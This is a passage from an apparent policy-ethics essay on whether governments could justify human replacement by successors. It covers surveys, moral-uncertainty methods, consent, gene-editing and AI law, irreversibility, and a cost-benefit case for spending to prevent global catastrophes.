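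People who already work on reducing existential risk answer differently. Of 28 participants who gave the expected ranking and considered this their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys, from the United States and China, on how extinction compares with other public concerns. In each country, about two thirds of participants or slightly more said that extinction in the next century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent before prevention should become society's highest priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 percent.

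How the question was asked made a large difference. When the researchers asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority". When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues gave Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value and told them to apply it. The training didn't change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Perhaps they couldn't transfer the method to a new subject, or already reasoned in roughly that way. They may also care more about present suffering, or doubt that money would reduce the risk much. Whatever the explanation, officials probably won't persuade the public with calculations like those in the previous sections.

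None of these studies included a question comparing extinction with replacement by a successor, and no large survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included one either. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) found that most Americans see good reasons both for and against developing superhuman AI, but we can't infer much about *r* from that. Someone could oppose the technology only because it might kill people, and still think the successors it created would live well.

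There isn't much evidence about philosophers' views either. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced a survey of roughly 50 questions, some of them about replacement by a new species, but the results don't appear to have come out. Readers complained that some questions were ambiguous and that others required predictions nobody could make. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers), a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, asked whether someone whose brain was replaced by a digital copy would survive. About 54 percent favoured "death" and 27 percent "survival". If a government encouraged everyone to upload, most of these philosophers would therefore expect those who did to die.

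### Deciding when people disagree about *r*

Even a single official may be unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose she is deciding whether to build the colony of artificial minds, which lowers the chance that humans continue from 90 to 70 percent and creates a 28 percent chance that only successors do. She has 50 percent confidence in the view that only a human future has value, which makes *r* 0. She has 30 percent confidence in a view that makes *r* 1, and 20 percent in the total view, on which a large and happy population of successors had an *r* of 6.4.

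She could choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, a method that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory recommends it. The official works out how much better or worse building would be according to each theory, multiplies by her confidence in that theory, and adds up the results:

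0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.59 ≈ 0.24

The answer is positive, so she should build the colony, even though this result comes mostly from a view in which she has only 20 percent confidence.

But the sum makes sense only if the three theories measure value in the same units. It gives the human future a value of 1 on every theory, so the successors' future is worth 6.4 on the total view. We could instead give each theory's *best* future a value of 1. On the total view, the successors' future would then be worth 1 and the human future about 0.16. The successors' future would still be 6.4 times as good on that view, because only the units have changed.

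| View | Confidence | Gain from building if the human future is worth 1 | Gain if each view's best future is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a human future has value | 50% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Successors are as good as humans | 30% | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Total view, *r* = 6.4 | 20% | +1.59 | +0.25 |
| Weighted total | | +0.24 | −0.03 |

Now she should refuse. Her moral beliefs and the facts are the same, and only the exchange rate between the theories has changed. Neither theory contains that exchange rate, just as the rules of chess and tennis don't determine how many pawns a set is worth.

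MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling the theories so that each one's values have the same spread, which gives every theory a similar influence on the decision. This is fairer than letting the theory with the largest numbers determine the result, but it gives equal influence to a theory on which hardly anything is at stake. It also doesn't help with theories that produce no *r*, such as the wide person-affecting view on which the three futures can't be ranked.

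The *moral parliament*, which Bostrom proposed in 2009, does not require a common scale. The official imagines a parliament of 100 delegates who represent the three views in proportion to her confidence in them. In a simple vote, the 50 delegates who care only about humans would oppose the colony and the other 50 would support it. But the delegates can bargain. Those who care only about humans might accept a colony on a distant moon that had no claim to anything people need, and the delegates for the total view might prefer that to no colony.

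In a simple majority vote, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore suggests that the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Even a large majority then has some reason to compromise. But nobody can say exactly what imaginary delegates would agree to, and an official might assume they would agree with her.

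Both methods were designed for one person's uncertainty, and using them to govern other people goes beyond that purpose. If an official puts her own 50, 30 and 20 percent into the formula, she governs by her own moral opinions, however carefully she has weighed them, and her voters might have completely different opinions. The methods can improve her advice, but a real parliament still has to represent people, including those whose views she considers hopeless.

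### Choices that don't depend on *r*

Governments can often choose well without agreeing on *r*. One option *dominates* another if it is better at every value of *r*. In the earlier example with four options, developing artificial minds slowly, and only to protect people, dominated doing nothing. A minister who thinks machines are worthless and one who would willingly let them take over the planet should therefore both prefer the slow plan to inaction.

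When no option dominates, the comparison can still show which disagreements affect the decision. The colony is worth building only if *r* is above about 0.71. Two ministers who put *r* at 0.2 and 0.6 disagree about machines, but both should vote against building it. If they put *r* at 0.6 and 0.9, their votes should differ, and they need to discuss the value of a successor's life. More engineering data will bring them to the same vote only if it changes the odds.

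Sometimes changing the plan is easier than changing anyone's mind. Suppose engineers redesign the colony so that humans have an 88 percent chance of continuing, successors alone have a 10 percent chance, and the chance that nothing continues is still 2 percent. Building is now better if

0.88 + 0.10*r* > 0.90

which is true for any *r* above 0.2. The ministers at 0.6 and 0.9 can both support the new plan without settling their argument.

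No calculation of this kind can determine what *r* should be. The figure of 6.4, for example, assumes the total view, and people who reject that view have no reason to accept the figure, however precise the arithmetic. An adviser who reports that a plan has an "expected value of 0.87" has therefore included a moral judgement in what looks like a technical finding. It would be more honest to report the probabilities and the value of *r* at which the recommendation changes.

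### Who could consent?

Nobody has the authority over humanity that a patient has over her own body. A company's directors can risk their shareholders' money, but the shareholders have no right to risk everyone else's lives, so they can't give that right to the directors.

A majority has a better claim to decide. We let majorities impose some risks on everyone, such as those from traffic and nuclear power, partly because society could hardly function if every person had a veto. The people who lose a vote can also try to reverse the decision at the next election. But after humanity had been replaced, no humans would be left to vote. If 60 percent of people voted for replacement, the more than three billion who voted against it or didn't vote would never have another chance to persuade the majority.

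One generation also can't consent for everyone affected. About 130 million babies are now born each year. Even if a handover halved that number, nearly two billion people would be born during the first thirty years and grow up in a world whose future others had already decided. We can't discount them as people who would never exist, since they would be born.

Requiring unanimous consent for such a choice would let one person block a measure that protects everyone. Refusing to build the colony also leaves a 10 percent chance that nothing continues, a risk to which nobody consented. The best approach is to treat creating successors differently from ending humanity. A majority may reasonably decide to create successors, but winning a vote would not give it the right to stop the minority from raising human children.

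The successors' consent wouldn't solve the problem. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that informed consent can't reliably protect even a digital mind as capable as an adult human, because its makers may have designed it to consent. Giving digital minds a vote wouldn't help either, because they are easy to copy. Suppose three billion humans favour a handover and five billion oppose it. A company could create a majority of six billion to five by making three billion copies of one digital mind that favours the handover.

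People can also accept replacement for reasons that have little to do with its merits. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that many people find the risks of AI painful to think about, and that an ideology that makes replacement seem heroic or inevitable can spread because it relieves that pain. This is a reason to distrust a single vote cast when people are frightened, though it doesn't show that the ideology is false.

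Even if everyone wanted the same outcome, humanity would have trouble making the decision together. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A group can lose that ability if its members cannot decide together, and it loses it completely if it ceases to exist. By this definition, humanity would lose all control even in a replacement that everyone wanted. That isn't always a reason to refuse, because people also give up control of their property when they die and leave it to their children, but humanity could no longer change its mind.

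A government also couldn't avoid the problem by declaring that the machines *are* humanity. According to *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026), whether a later entity should count as the same party as an earlier one is a separate governance decision, which facts about resemblance or descent don't settle. A parliament could make that decision for some legal purpose, such as letting machines honour our treaties, but it couldn't make people who had refused replacement agree to it.

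### What the law already does

Existing law deals more with altering humans than with replacing them. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. It binds the roughly thirty countries that have ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany. The rule applies however well the descendants would live, so it forbids an edit that would spare a family a fatal disease as well as one that would start a new species.

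UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, also from 1997, calls the genome "the heritage of humanity" in a symbolic sense. It says heritable interventions could be contrary to human dignity. The declaration isn't binding, and "heritage" can support more than one policy, because preserving a heritage can mean repairing it as well as keeping what is already there.

In 2002 the American lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi went much further and proposed a treaty that would require countries to ban reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes. They argued that altering the species could be a new kind of crime against humanity. They feared that enhanced people would see the rest of us as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, or that unenhanced people would attack first. They also thought that no scientist or company had the authority to make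 such a change on everyone's behalf.

Their point about authority is stronger than their prediction of genocide. One child with an edited gene for cholesterol doesn't threaten anyone, and many people with very different abilities already live together peacefully. But no single edit would create a new species, so a law that prohibited only obviously species-altering acts might never apply. A ban on all heritable edits avoids this problem because it applies from the first edit, but it would also prevent some harmless and useful ones.

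Most countries with rules on heritable editing ban it. A 2020 review led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with policies on the subject prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None expressly permitted it. China tightened its law after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 and went to prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has used budget legislation to stop the drug regulator from considering trials. These barriers have come under pressure from several American start-ups, which in 2025 were seeking to develop embryo editing. That year, three organisations in the gene-therapy field called for a ten-year international moratorium.

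AI rules deal mainly with catastrophe. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should assess, among other things, the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. That could prevent a violent takeover, but the code doesn't address a handover that people choose, or one that happens because they gradually stop having children. No AI law or official statement of 2025 or 2026 seems to treat peaceful replacement as a separate issue. The closest rules may be the Idaho and Utah laws that deny AI legal personhood. These would make it harder for machines to own the land and companies that a successor would need, but would also leave conscious machines without legal protection.

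### Choices that cannot be undone

Uncertainty favours a ban on replacing humanity, because a later parliament could lift the ban but couldn't undo the replacement. But waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies before a treatment arrives. An official who always chooses the option that looks reversible may overlook such losses, so it is better to ask which possibilities each option leaves open, for whom, and for how long.

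Some transformative technologies are easier to reverse than others. If a gene edit turns out badly, later parents could try to reverse it. Its effects might also become rarer as edited people have children with unedited ones, as long as some unedited people remain. A person who uploads her mind can return to life in her body if it is kept alive, but not if the scanner destroys her brain.

If artificial minds are conscious, turning them off may kill them, so creating them may not be the easiest choice to reverse, even though we can turn a computer off. A government that creates a million conscious minds as an experiment becomes responsible for them and can't simply delete them when the experiment ends. If they also have votes and property, the government may lack the power as well as the right to go back. The irreversible decision may therefore come long before the last human dies.

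Rules can keep some of these choices open. A licence for embryo editing could expire unless parliament renews it, and a country could preserve a large unedited population. A treaty on digital minds could limit their numbers until people know more about their welfare. Each rule has a drawback. If a technology cures a painful disease, children will suffer during a ten-year review so that everyone else stays free to reconsider. The delay may be justified when the choice would commit all later generations, but not when the treatment affects only the consenting adult who takes it.

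### When nobody can foresee the results

Even well-chosen rules may have long-run effects that nobody could predict, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. One of them, James Lenman, imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Sparing her was right as far as anyone could tell, but the results were appalling. If one such act can have effects so far in the future, it seems hopeless to predict how a new kind of mind will affect the next million years.

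Greaves has argued that many cases are less troubling than they look. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant in a thousand years, but so might leaving her on the kerb. We have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the possibilities cancel out. The hard cases are those where we have reasons on both sides but can't weigh them against each other. Artificial minds might prevent wars by advising governments, or cause them by making weapons cheaper. Suppose there is one good argument that the colony would raise the chance of a flourishing distant future by 3 percentage points, and another that it would lower it by 4. Unless we know how much weight each argument deserves, we can't tell whether the overall effect is good.

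One reply is that the long-term effects of preventing extinction are easier to predict than those of most policies. The effects of a tax law usually fade as later governments amend it. If later events have a 5 percent chance per decade of undoing a policy, its effects will last about 200 years on average. But extinction is permanent, so we can be confident that preventing it this century will affect whether people exist in a thousand years, unless something else kills them first.

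This solves only half of the problem, because knowing that there will be people doesn't tell us whether their lives will be good. The same is true of successors, and we know even less about them. We can still prefer policies whose benefits don't depend on the distant future. Better disease surveillance, for example, would save lives next year whatever happens in the year 3000.

### Counting only the people alive now

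In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case for spending much more on prevention on benefits of this nearer kind. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by Ord, they combine a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war into a 17 percent risk over the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

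They then list measures that the United States could take, such as developing better protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new pathogens and funding research on AI safety. They expect the whole programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes like this:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 180,000 American lives in expectation.
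2. American regulators put a value on each life saved, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million, the lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
3. Regulators count later benefits for less. If all the benefits come after ten years, a discount of 7 percent a year reduces them to $646 billion.
4. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth about $517 billion to them alone.

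The benefits exceed the $400 billion cost even if future generations are given no value. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a more typical value per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The weakest step is estimating how much the programme would reduce the risk, which nobody can measure. Counting all the benefits to Americans, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is only one thirtieth of the risk if the risk this decade is 1.85 percent, but if the true risk is a tenth as large, the programme must remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. The case is strongest for measures that would also help in smaller disasters. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks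 about as bad as COVID-19, whose frequency we can estimate from history.

They prefer this argument to one based on trillions of future lives because the latter would require sacrifices that most voters in a democracy would refuse. If losing the future would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should be willing to cut pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without requiring such sacrifices, but officials can rarely use those views to work out how much to spend, as they can with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

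Shulman and Thornley also think that stopping at the ordinary test would lose little safety, because the most effective measures pass it and each further measure has less risk left to remove. If an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and an escaped pathogen has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, the overall risk is 1 percent. A measure that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point, and a second measure that then halves the other removes only a quarter of a point.

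Counting only present people also has dangers. A regulator using this method could approve a large gamble if it offered people now alive centuries of extra life, as in Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence. The regulator would also find almost nothing wrong with a peaceful replacement of humanity, because there would be no early deaths to price if the last humans lived comfortably and died of old age.

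A broader cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. American regulators have already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley suggest applying this to refuges in which a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, that would justify spending $1.65 billion annually. We could also ask what people would pay to ensure that humans still exist in a thousand years. The answers would show how much people care, but the rich could offer more than the poor, and people who want machines to succeed us could offer money too.
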